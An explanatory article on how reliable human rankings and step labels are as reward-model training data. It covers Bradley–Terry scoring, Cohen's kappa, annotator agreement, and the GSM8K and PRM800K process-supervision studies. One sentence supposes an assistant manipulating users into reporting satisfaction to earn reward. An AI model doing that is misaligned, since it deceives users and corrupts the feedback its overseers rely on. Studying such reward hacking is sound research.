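# How reliable are human rankings of reasoning as training data for reward models?

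## How rankings of solutions become a reward, and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Human annotators compare several answers to the same question and mark which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the first model, the policy, to write answers that score well. They developed the method on summaries and chat, where quality is largely a matter of opinion, but they also apply it to mathematics, code and other technical work, where an answer can be plainly wrong and the annotator may not notice. The value of the judgements then depends on how often annotators are right. This is hard to measure, and most published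 figures are instead for how often annotators agree with one another, which is easier to measure.

### One question, three solutions

Suppose a language model produces three solutions to this problem: if someone rolls two fair dice, what is the chance that at least one shows a six?

- Solution A reads, in full, "1 − (5/6)² = 11/36".
- Solution B explains that it is easier to count the misses. Each die misses with probability 5/6, so both miss with probability 25/36, which leaves 11/36, or about 31%, for at least one six.
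- Solution C observes that each die has a one-in-six chance, that either die will do, and that the two chances therefore add up to 1/3, or about 33%. It does this in three well-turned sentences.

C is wrong because adding the chances counts the double six twice. C's answer of 12/36 is so close to the right answer, 11/36, that checking whether the number looks plausible will not catch the mistake.

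A careful annotator ranks B first, A second and C last. This ranking implies that B beats A, B beats C and A beats C. Each of these three comparisons becomes a preference label, a record that an annotator judged one answer to a question better than another. A ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each answer can be paired with K−1 others and multiplying K by K−1 counts every pair twice. Four answers give six pairs and nine give 36.

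Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time, because each ranking yields many pairs and so comparisons can be collected faster. Pairs from the same ranking turned out to be strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept every pair from a given question together in one training step. The correlation also means that an annotator who misjudges one answer can make several labels false. In the dice example, wrongly placing C first makes two of the three labels false. In a ranking of nine, placing the worst answer first produces eight false labels.

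The annotators' instructions determine which answer counts as "better". Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness, when labeling training data. They reversed the order for their final evaluations. The order matters little for a poem. For the dice question, it matters only if the annotator notices that C is false, because an annotator who misses this will find C very helpful.

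A label is also relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. If the model had produced only C and something worse, an annotator could validly have labelled C the winner. In mathematics, developers who have an answer key can do without the annotator by automatically pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. But a key covers only the final answer. Someone still has to judge whether the steps follow, whether a proof holds and whether a reader could learn from the explanation.

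### From pairs to scores

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A neural network more naturally produces a score r that can take any value, positive or negative, so, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, derives it, one sets p = e^r and divides through:

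P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 2, A a score of 1 and C a score of −1. It predicts that an annotator will prefer B to A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and B to C with probability σ(3) = 0.95. Only the differences between scores enter the formula, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten to all three would change none of these predictions.

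The reward model starts with poor scores and improves them by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the labels. For a single label the loss is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

With natural logarithms this comes to 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. For the scores above and the careful annotator's three labels, the average loss is 0.16. Training nudges the network's parameters to bring the average down over the whole dataset, and the strongest nudges come from labels that contradict the current scores, false labels included. (A later section follows a false label through to the trained system.)

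If many annotators compare B with A and 73% choose B, the loss is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, or about 1. The gap between two scores therefore estimates the log-odds that people will prefer one answer to the other. Correctness affects the scores only to the extent that it influenced the annotators' choices. In principle, a divided vote should also produce a small gap, which would be a useful warning to anyone reading the scores.

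In practice, reward models tend not to reflect disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two datasets of chat answers in which several annotators had judged every pair. The models favoured one answer about as decisively when the annotators had split as when they had agreed, even when the researchers trained them on each annotator's label instead of the majority verdict.

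Once the reward model is trained, it scores the policy's answers, and the policy is updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT adds a penalty that limits how far the policy can move from the model it started as. Best-of-N selection avoids the compute needed to train the policy, and instead samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With either method, the reward model scores thousands of answers that no person reads.

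### Agreement, raw and corrected

The simplest check on the labels is percentage agreement, which is how often two people judging the same pairs make the same choice. But two annotators who share a habit will often match without looking at the content. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

Here is an invented case. Two annotators judge 100 pairs of solutions, each pair made up of one long solution and one short one.

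| | Second annotator prefers long | Second annotator prefers short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator prefers long | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First annotator prefers short | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They match on 60 + 15 = 75 pairs, so percentage agreement is 75%. Now imagine that each annotator had kept the same taste for length but picked pairs at random. Both would choose the long solution with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both the short one with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Chance alone would give 60% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators filled:

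κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

If both annotators had split their votes evenly between long and short, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) therefore advises researchers to report a chance-corrected measure instead of raw percentages. Kappa can also be very high when the question is narrow. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, graders marked criteria as pass or fail after the researchers had filtered the criteria down to substantive requirements. The automated grader matched human experts 96.2% of the time, against 57.6% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.91. The experts matched each other 99.8% of the time.

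Agreement on general preferences is much lower. The figure usually quoted is from Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who reported that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, as it roughly is when answers appear in random order and ties aren't allowed, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. A separate group of annotators, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, even though only the first group had been screened. The researchers had selected that group partly for agreement with their own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%.

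Hiring better labelers would not remove the disagreement, because researchers disagree too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers compared summaries of Reddit posts themselves and agreed with each other 73% of the time, with an error of 4 points. They agreed about 65% of the time on hard pairs and 80% on easy ones, so an agreement rate depends partly on which answers the researchers chose to compare.

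More recent agreement rates are similar. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts from fields such as law, nursing and finance compared a model's work with a human professional's, and agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. That figure gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so it is not exactly comparable to the InstructGPT figure. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. If the same is true of comparisons between models, agreement should fall as models improve.

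*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) shows how much measured agreement depends on the counting rule. In the study, 33 students on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of chat answers, with two students judging each pair. They could choose "no preference", and did so 20% of the time. The two students gave identical verdicts on 59% of pairs. Counting "no preference" as compatible with any verdict raised agreement to 81%. Weighted kappa, which penalises opposite verdicts more than near misses, was 0.40. All three figures describe the same labels, so an agreement figure in an abstract is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. The students also rated each answer separately on a scale of one to five, and the preferences implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choices only 60% of the time.

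### What 73% agreement implies about accuracy

It is tempting to read an agreement rate as a rough accuracy rate. Under strong assumptions there is a formula. Suppose every pair has a truly better answer, each annotator picks it with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this expression equal to 0.73 gives a q of about 0.84, which would mean that about one label in six is wrong. The equation also has a second solution, about 0.16, which would mean that annotators are usually wrong. Agreement alone cannot rule this out.

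Even if errors are independent on each pair, 84% accuracy is a best case, because pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose 40% of the pairs are so easy that nobody errs. For overall agreement to be 73%, agreement on the rest must be 55%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 66% on those pairs and 79% overall. The easy pairs raise the average, but about a third of the labels are wrong on the hard pairs, where the reward model most needs guidance.

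Independence is the more serious problem. In the dice example, two annotators who both learned at school that "or means add" will both choose C. They agree, and nothing in the agreement figure distinguishes that from two people who both got it right. If w is the share of pairs that both annotators get wrong together, and they are equally accurate, the general relation is

accuracy = (1 + agreement) / 2 − w

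When errors are independent, w is small, about 0.03 in the case above, and 0.865 − 0.03 gives the same 84% accuracy. If instead 20 of every 100 pairs contain a wrong solution fluent enough to fool both annotators, and the annotators err independently on the other 80 with 78.5% accuracy, they still agree on 73 pairs but each is right only 63% of the time. By itself, an agreement rate of 73% is compatible with any accuracy from 13.5% to 86.5%. Finding w requires gold labels, which are judgements treated as true because they rest on tests, a known answer or careful expert review.

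One result from Stiennon and colleagues allows a partial check of whether annotators err independently. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. This is close to the 78% expected if annotators and researchers are all equally accurate and err independently, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from individual mistakes that a vote can cancel. But the check measured agreement with the researchers, so it could not have detected a mistake that they shared with the annotators. It also concerned summaries, which hardly ever involve a wrong but tempting derivation.

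High agreement can even indicate a problem with the data. When the researchers in that project discussed their comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. The discussion may well have uncovered real errors, but afterwards the verdicts were no longer independent. Language models used as annotators raise a similar worry. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, and language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. *TaP* treats this as a sign of quality. Dsouza and Kovatchev saw the same pattern in their data but thought it might indicate bias and a lack of diversity among the models, and agreement figures alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

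Kraus and Kroll retell an older case from research on television violence. The researchers focused so much on getting their coders to agree that they ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders were consistently applying rules that no longer matched what people mean by violence.

### Why annotators disagree about reasoning

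Two people can rank the same pair of technical solutions differently because one of them missed an error. In the dice example, the annotator who ranks C above A has missed one. This disagreement has a correct answer, and pointing out the double six should resolve it.

Pointing out facts does not help when annotators have seen the same facts but weigh them differently. A and B are both correct, but a physicist in a hurry may prefer A, a teacher may prefer B, and someone who cares about rigour may complain that A never mentions that the dice are independent. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that changing the weights given to criteria can reverse a verdict. In their example, two answers to a question about travel to a campus each pass two of four criteria. One answer names two options and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and stays short.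 If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. Instructions that list correctness, completeness and concision without ranking them do not determine a winner, so annotators have to decide for themselves how to weigh them.

Two solutions may also be equally good, such as two versions of solution B with slightly different wording, and an annotator forced to choose between them can only guess. Real ties are common. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a filtered version of a chat dataset called MultiPref in which 26% of all annotations were ties, and the researchers ignored them in both training and evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties and then dropped them too. Some interfaces don't let annotators mark ties. An early eight-point scale from Anthropic,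 which Lambert describes in *Lecture 8*, has no midpoint, so annotators must favour one answer. Forced choices between equally good solutions pull agreement towards 50% even when nobody has made a mistake, so a low agreement figure can understate accuracy, while shared errors can make a figure overstate it.

In ordinary chat, missed errors seem to account for a minority of disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed pairs from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and assigned causes to each pair, often more than one. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous request in about a fifth of each. Factual errors or broken outputs were a cause in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. However, these are mostly open-ended requests, and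 there is no reason to expect the same proportions for proofs or programs.

There is also evidence that differing weights explain only part of the disagreement. In MultiPref, annotators scored answers on separate criteria and gave an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues looked at pairs in which one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so that no positive weighting could reverse the result. The overall verdict contradicted the annotator's own scores only 0.6% of the time, but it contradicted the average scores of the other annotators 28.8% of the time. Weights cannot explain that gap, because annotators were consistent with their own scores but judged the same answers differently on the criteria. For technical work this is more worrying than differing weights, since annotators may also disagree about whether the solution is right.

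A clear procedure somewhat improves agreement between annotators. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gave three annotators a fixed protocol with four axes of comparison and explicit labels for ties. Pairwise kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.77, and all three annotators gave the same label on 70 of 100 items. The paper concludes that the task is objectively decidable. A more cautious conclusion is that the protocol gave the annotators the same question to answer, but their agreement doesn't show that their answers were right.

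Standard practice treats any remaining disagreement as noise and removes it by majority vote, but some researchers object. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the idea that aggregation recovers a true signal among the method's hidden assumptions, and adds that some labels may come from people who had no preference until they were asked. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or several equally valid views, and that how labels are combined determines which of those views the system is trained on. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea by building reward models that predict a spread of scores instead of a single number, and these were better at distinguishing pairs that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

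Kraus and Kroll sensibly distinguish tasks with one true label from tasks that draw on people's backgrounds and beliefs. When annotators disagree about how many times a name appears in a document, someone has made a mistake, but in the second kind of task, disagreement is part of what the researcher set out to measure. Judging a technical solution involves both. Whether 1/3 is correct has one true answer, while whether an explanation is clear depends mostly on the reader's background, and a single preference label combines the two judgments. Even when there is one true answer, a split vote is informative because it may mark an error that is hard to see. If two of three annotators are misled by solution C, the dissenter has the only correct label, and taking the majority vote discards it.

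## Grade-school mathematics: agreeing on the first wrong step

Grade-school word problems ought to be the easiest place to get reliable judgements of reasoning, because most adults can do the mathematics and every problem has one right answer. Researchers can also ask where a solution first goes wrong, which is a much more definite question than which of two solutions is better. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) put this question to annotators at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a public collection of problems.

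The models in the study are now outdated, but the findings about the annotators remain more relevant. The best model got 12.7% of final answers wrong, and in February 2025 *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* described GSM8K as a benchmark that the field deemed "saturated".

### The task and the screening

Each annotator saw a problem, the reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step "where the information expressed is incorrect", or one after which "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing it. The researchers then labelled every step before the mark as correct and every step from the mark onwards as incorrect. This turned 1,560 judged solutions into 9,856 step labels, about six per solution, so one oversight can produce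 several false labels. For example, if the first mistake is in the second of six steps and the annotator misses it, five labels are false.

Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the screening test, which required them to judge at least three of four solutions correctly. Three of the researchers had agreed unanimously on the first major mistake in each solution. Two annotators then marked each problem in an apparently random fifth of the training set, and the researchers dropped the four annotators who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time on these problems. Dropping their work removed 21% of the training labels and reduced the number of annotated problems from 675 to 530.

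The four-question test let some weak annotators through, which is unsurprising because someone who finds the right step only 60% of the time will get at least three of the four right on nearly half of attempts. The researchers checked by hand whether the dissenters were right in the disputed cases, and found that the four had typically made mistakes.

After this filtering, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the two figures are close because annotators had many possible verdicts and so would rarely match by chance. For example, two people guessing evenly among six steps and "no mistake" would match 14% of the time.

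The 92% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured it on the same double-marked problems they had used to decide which annotators to drop. They acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small, because most annotators were either clearly good or clearly bad. Other projects got lower agreement on similar material. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) had teachers mark the first error in solutions to GSM8K problems, again with a reference solution available, and reported a kappa of 0.75.

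For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and required them to pass an exam. The first three annotators all gave the same verdict on only 66.7% of flawed GSM8K solutions. That is about the rate we would expect if each annotator independently found the agreed step 87% of the time, in which case two annotators would match about 76% of the time. Even these figures exclude solutions that the researchers discarded because no three of five annotators gave the same verdict. Across all four problem sets, they discarded about 30% of solutions.

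### When the final answer is right

Uesato and colleagues used a different judgement to evaluate their models. Two annotators decided whether the reasoning was sound throughout in solutions with correct final answers, 200 from each of ten models. They agreed 87% of the time, slightly less than the earlier 92%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.34.

The formula for kappa can be run backwards to find the chance agreement c behind these figures:

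(0.87 − c) / (1 − c) = 0.34, so c = 0.53 / 0.66 ≈ 0.80

Chance alone would give about 80% agreement, and the annotators added only seven points out of a possible twenty.

Chance agreement is so high because annotators approve nearly everything. If both approve the same share, that share has to be about 89%, and 100 solutions would divide roughly like this:

| | Second annotator: sound | Second annotator: flawed | Total |
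|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: sound | 82.5 | 6.5 | 89 |
| First annotator: flawed | 6.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

When one annotator objects to a solution, the other objects to it only 41% of the time (4.5 out of 11). Overall agreement would rise to 89% if the second annotator were replaced by someone who approved every solution without reading it.

Lopsided verdicts lower kappa, as in the earlier example of long and short solutions. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a more extreme example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because they had passed almost every dog. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the agreed cases were split evenly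 between passes and fails, the same seven disagreements gave a kappa of 0.77. So 0.34 does not show that DeepMind's annotators were careless, and comparing it directly with the 0.915 is unfair.

Kowalska and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each category, which gives less reassuring results. The examiners' agreement was 94% on "fit" but 22% on "unfit". When human labels are used to teach a reward model what bad reasoning looks like, the rare category is the one that matters, and agreement on it is 41% in the table above.

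*Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a study of AI models that reason about audio, shows the same pattern. Two annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether a piece of reasoning was valid, but their kappa was −0.03. The researchers attribute the low kappa to skewed labels and rely on the raw percentage instead. But a kappa near zero means that the annotators agreed about as often as they would have by chance, even at 94%. They agreed on half of the pairs when asked which of two pieces of reasoning was *better*, the question that preference labels depend on.

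### Why sound reasoning is hard to certify

Uesato and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that a solution with a wrong final answer often has a fairly clear-cut bad step, whereas it can be hard to tell whether a solution with a right answer has any wrong step.

The definition of a major mistake probably contributes too. When the final answer is wrong, the annotator knows there is an error and can compare numbers with the reference solution until they differ. When the answer is right, there may be no error, and the second half of the definition hardly helps because the solution did reach the correct answer. The annotator must then decide whether "the information expressed is incorrect", which people can judge strictly or leniently.

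The paper prints five randomly chosen solutions that had the right answer but were marked as flawed by an annotator. One of them, about a leaking boat, is plainly bad. The boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed, and the solution correctly puts the shore 80 feet away. It then gives the leak as 0.2 litres for every ten feet, multiplies 80 by 0.2 to get 1.6, and gives 1.6 litres as the amount the boat holds. The final answer of 16 is correct but doesn't follow from any of these steps.

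In another of the five, Anakin catches 10 starfish, 6 sea horses and 3 clownfish at the beach. Locsin catches 5 fewer starfish, 3 fewer sea horses and 2 more clownfish. The solution works out Locsin's catch as 5, 3 and 5, adds the two totals, 19 and 13, and answers 32. The solution has no errors, but the annotator had marked a blank step just before the final answer. The researchers say they would have called the solution correct.

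In a third case, the mark is closer to a quibble. Carl buys 60 cookies at ten cents each, and the step marked wrong correctly gives his spending as $6. The only visible flaw is that the model entered the price into its calculator as 0.1000000000000002. The researchers don't object to this mark, but a second annotator might well accept the solution. Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate, though they show how an 11% objection rate can include both real nonsense and marks that few people would defend.

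*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning into types. It calls solutions like the boat one "miracle steps", because a correct expression suddenly appears after invalid work. In numerical coincidences, an unsound method happens to give the right number. Other solutions contain errors that don't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks only for the absolute value of x.

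Whether that last solution counts as flawed depends on the annotators' instructions. It does under DeepMind's definition, because the step states something false. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allowed annotators to disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer, so some of them might have accepted it. Published rates of flawed reasoning are therefore hard to compare across projects, even when the annotators are equally good.

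Disagreements between annotators are usually resolved by adjudication. In *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), two annotators labelled every solution and a supervisor reviewed any discrepancy. This produces a single label, but many cases may need review. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning questions, annotators disagreed about whether the final answer was correct in 0.3% of responses and about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9%. Longer responses offer more chances to disagree, which accounts for part of the gap.

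### What the disagreement does to the results

Uesato and colleagues measured how often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which they call the trace error rate. They average the two annotators' verdicts, which gives one model a rate of 12.1%. They also report that this model's rate would be 4.6% if a solution counted as flawed only when both annotators objected, and 19.6% if one objection were enough.

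Here are six of the ten models. "Imitation" means the researchers trained the model to copy the written solutions in GSM8K. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether final answers are right.

| Training | How the solution is chosen from 96 samples | Both object | Average | Either objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 4.6% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
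| Imitation | Majority vote | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 0.6% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | Outcome reward model | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| Rewarded by an outcome reward model only | Outcome reward model | 2.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Imitation, then rewarded by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

Some conclusions hold however errors are counted, but others, including one of the paper's main findings, do not. Letting a reward model choose among the imitation model's solutions lowers the trace error rate in all three columns. The paper also finds that rewarding a model through an outcome reward model, instead of directly for right answers, cuts the rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. But if both annotators must object, the rates are 2.1% and 2.6%, so the improvement comes entirely from solutions on which the annotators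 disagreed.

The bottom row gives the paper's headline result, 3.4%, an improvement on the 14.0% that earlier work had reported for another model. The two annotators never objected to the same solution. The figures don't show whether the 3.4% reflects real but subtle errors that each annotator catches only some of the time, or comes mostly from blank lines and calculator entries.

At rates this low, errors in the answer key matter. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 GSM8K test problems by examining those where the answer from OpenAI's o3 model differed from the key, and found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions. Together these make up about 2% of the problems, as large as several of the figures in the "both object" column.

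### Training on answers instead of steps

The researchers used their step labels to train a process reward model, which predicts after each step whether the reasoning so far is correct. They compared it with an outcome reward model, which needs no annotators because a program can check the final answer and give every step the same label. When used to select among the imitation model's solutions, the process reward model had a trace error rate of 3.5% and the outcome reward model 4.4%. Given how much the annotators disagreed, that difference is negligible, so the screening and marking added very little to what checking final answers already provided.

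This seems to be because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps anyway. On 162 held-out solutions, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Part of this gap is expected. If a solution goes wrong at step five, every step gets an incorrect outcome label, including the four good ones. A model that has read only those four steps can't predict the mistake, so it rates them highly, in agreement with the human labels. But the model also matched the human labels more often at the last step, where the two kinds of label differ only if a right answer follows flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally.

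They caution against generalising from this. In grade-school mathematics, bad reasoning seldom produces the right number, so a correct answer usually means the steps are correct too. In other domains, bad behaviour may help to produce a good outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

The caution was justified even within mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with right answers, but in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Later models trained only on outcomes did not reliably learn to find errors either. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier outcome-only methods on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The methods scored 57 and 64 out of 100, measured as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed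 and on sound solutions. A reward model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels for competition problems, scored 68.

Fan and colleagues then had a reward model write out its checking before giving its verdicts, and rewarded it only when its judgment of the final answer was right. Its score rose from 52 to 89.5 without any human step labels in this training. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, the same training improved the model's ability to find the first error by only about five points. An agent often fails because it left something out or gathered too little evidence, and in those cases there may be no clearly wrong step.

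## Competition mathematics: 800,000 step labels and their checks

DeepMind's step labels had added little, but there were few of them and the problems were easy. OpenAI tried again with harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems come from MATH, a public collection of competition problems, and a model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Other researchers still train process reward models on PRM800K and compare new kinds of label with it, so the quality of its labels matters beyond the original project.

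### Labelling a solution

Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. According to the instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. A correct step can therefore be labelled negative because it contains a computation that is hard to verify. Elsewhere the paper describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, including "subtly misleading" ones, which is hard to reconcile with "appropriate" and "reasonable".

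One problem in the dataset is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. In one solution, the first step restates the question and the second sets out a plan to compare prime factors. The annotator marked both neutral. The third step writes 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the annotator marked it negative. The annotator then labelled four alternative third steps, but never judged the remaining 13 steps of the solution. The whole task took under five minutes.

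In most of the dataset, annotators stopped at the first negative step. The researchers wanted a simple comparison with labels based on final answers, and stopping there also kept the cost down. It also meant that annotators didn't have to decide whether a step is correct if it follows properly from a false one. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), people labelled every step. They agreed 87.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, and the vast majority of disagreements came after an initial error.

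Annotators could see the correct final answer but had no reference solution, so they could tell that a solution with a wrong answer contained a mistake but had to find it themselves. Uesato and colleagues had given their annotators a reference solution, but the OpenAI researchers worried that doing so would bias annotators towards one way of solving the problem.

Before starting on the main part of the dataset, each annotator labelled 30 test solutions in which the researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. The pass mark was 75% agreement with these gold labels. This test is a much better filter than DeepMind's four questions. Someone who is right 60% of the time would pass it on about 4% of attempts, but would pass DeepMind's on nearly half. An annotator could still be admitted after getting seven of the 30 wrong. The researchers later mixed 10 to 20 test problems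 into each round of work, removed annotators whose quality had slipped too far, and used the results to write guidance on common mistakes.

Neither the paper nor the notes released with the data report how often two annotators agreed on ordinary solutions, how many people took or failed the test, or how the annotators who stayed did on later test problems. The 75% is only an entry requirement, so it shouldn't be quoted as the dataset's accuracy. Readers could calculate some of these missing figures from the unfiltered release of 1.09 million labels, which includes the test problems and an anonymous code for each annotator. But the researchers presumably chose test problems whose errors were clear enough to mark in advance, so agreement on them would probably be higher than on ordinary solutions.

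### Choosing solutions that fool the reward model

Many wrong solutions contain obvious errors that a reward model already detects, so labelling them improves it little. The researchers therefore sampled many solutions to each problem and selected "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which reached a wrong final answer but got a high score from the current reward model. Unless the final answer was graded incorrectly, the reward model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each. After annotators labelled a batch, the researchers retrained the reward model and used it to choose the next, for ten rounds in all.

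As a result, only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase end correctly. In a small first phase, where annotators chose between alternative next steps and could write their own, the figure was 85.1%. About 74% of the individual steps labelled in the main phase are still correct, since even a wrong solution usually begins with correct steps.

This selection makes each label more informative, but it also gives annotators the solutions most likely to fool them. If they habitually miss some kind of mistake, the reward model, which is trained on their earlier labels, will learn to score it highly, and they will then see more of it.

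Lightman and colleagues give an example of a mistake that the finished reward model failed to detect. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball into Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution has the correct total of 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges, but it includes only five in which the same colour is swapped, one for each colour, which gives 1/6. Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice moved and can return either one, so there are ten such exchanges and the answer is 1/3.

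An annotator reading quickly could accept "five colours, so five ways". Knowing that the answer is 1/3 helps a lot, because the annotator can't approve the whole solution, but they could still blame the wrong step. If they overlook the counting error and object to the division that follows, the faulty step gets a positive label. Knowing the answer doesn't help with solutions that reach it through bad reasoning, but annotators saw few of these because of how solutions were selected.

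The researchers estimated that a dataset of selected solutions would be as useful as a random one about 2.6 times its size. They couldn't afford to test this with human annotators, so they used their large reward model, trained on PRM800K, to label solutions for smaller reward models. They trained some of the smaller models on randomly chosen solutions and others on a selection in which 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest.

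This experiment leaves out the possible drawback that matters most for label quality, which is that people may make more mistakes on convincing solutions than on random ones. If they do, the gain with human annotators would have been smaller than 2.6. The simulation also didn't support the real procedure's repeated retraining of the model that selected solutions. When the researchers tried this, the process became unstable and the results were no better.

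### What the labels were good enough for

The researchers tested the process reward model on 500 held-out MATH problems. The GPT-4-based model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and picked the solution with the highest product of these probabilities. The chosen solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. That was clearly better than a majority vote, and better than an outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%.

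These results are from 2023, and models have since improved greatly. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) cites a score of over 96% for GPT-5 Pro on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. But the PRM800K result is still good evidence that imperfect labels can be useful.

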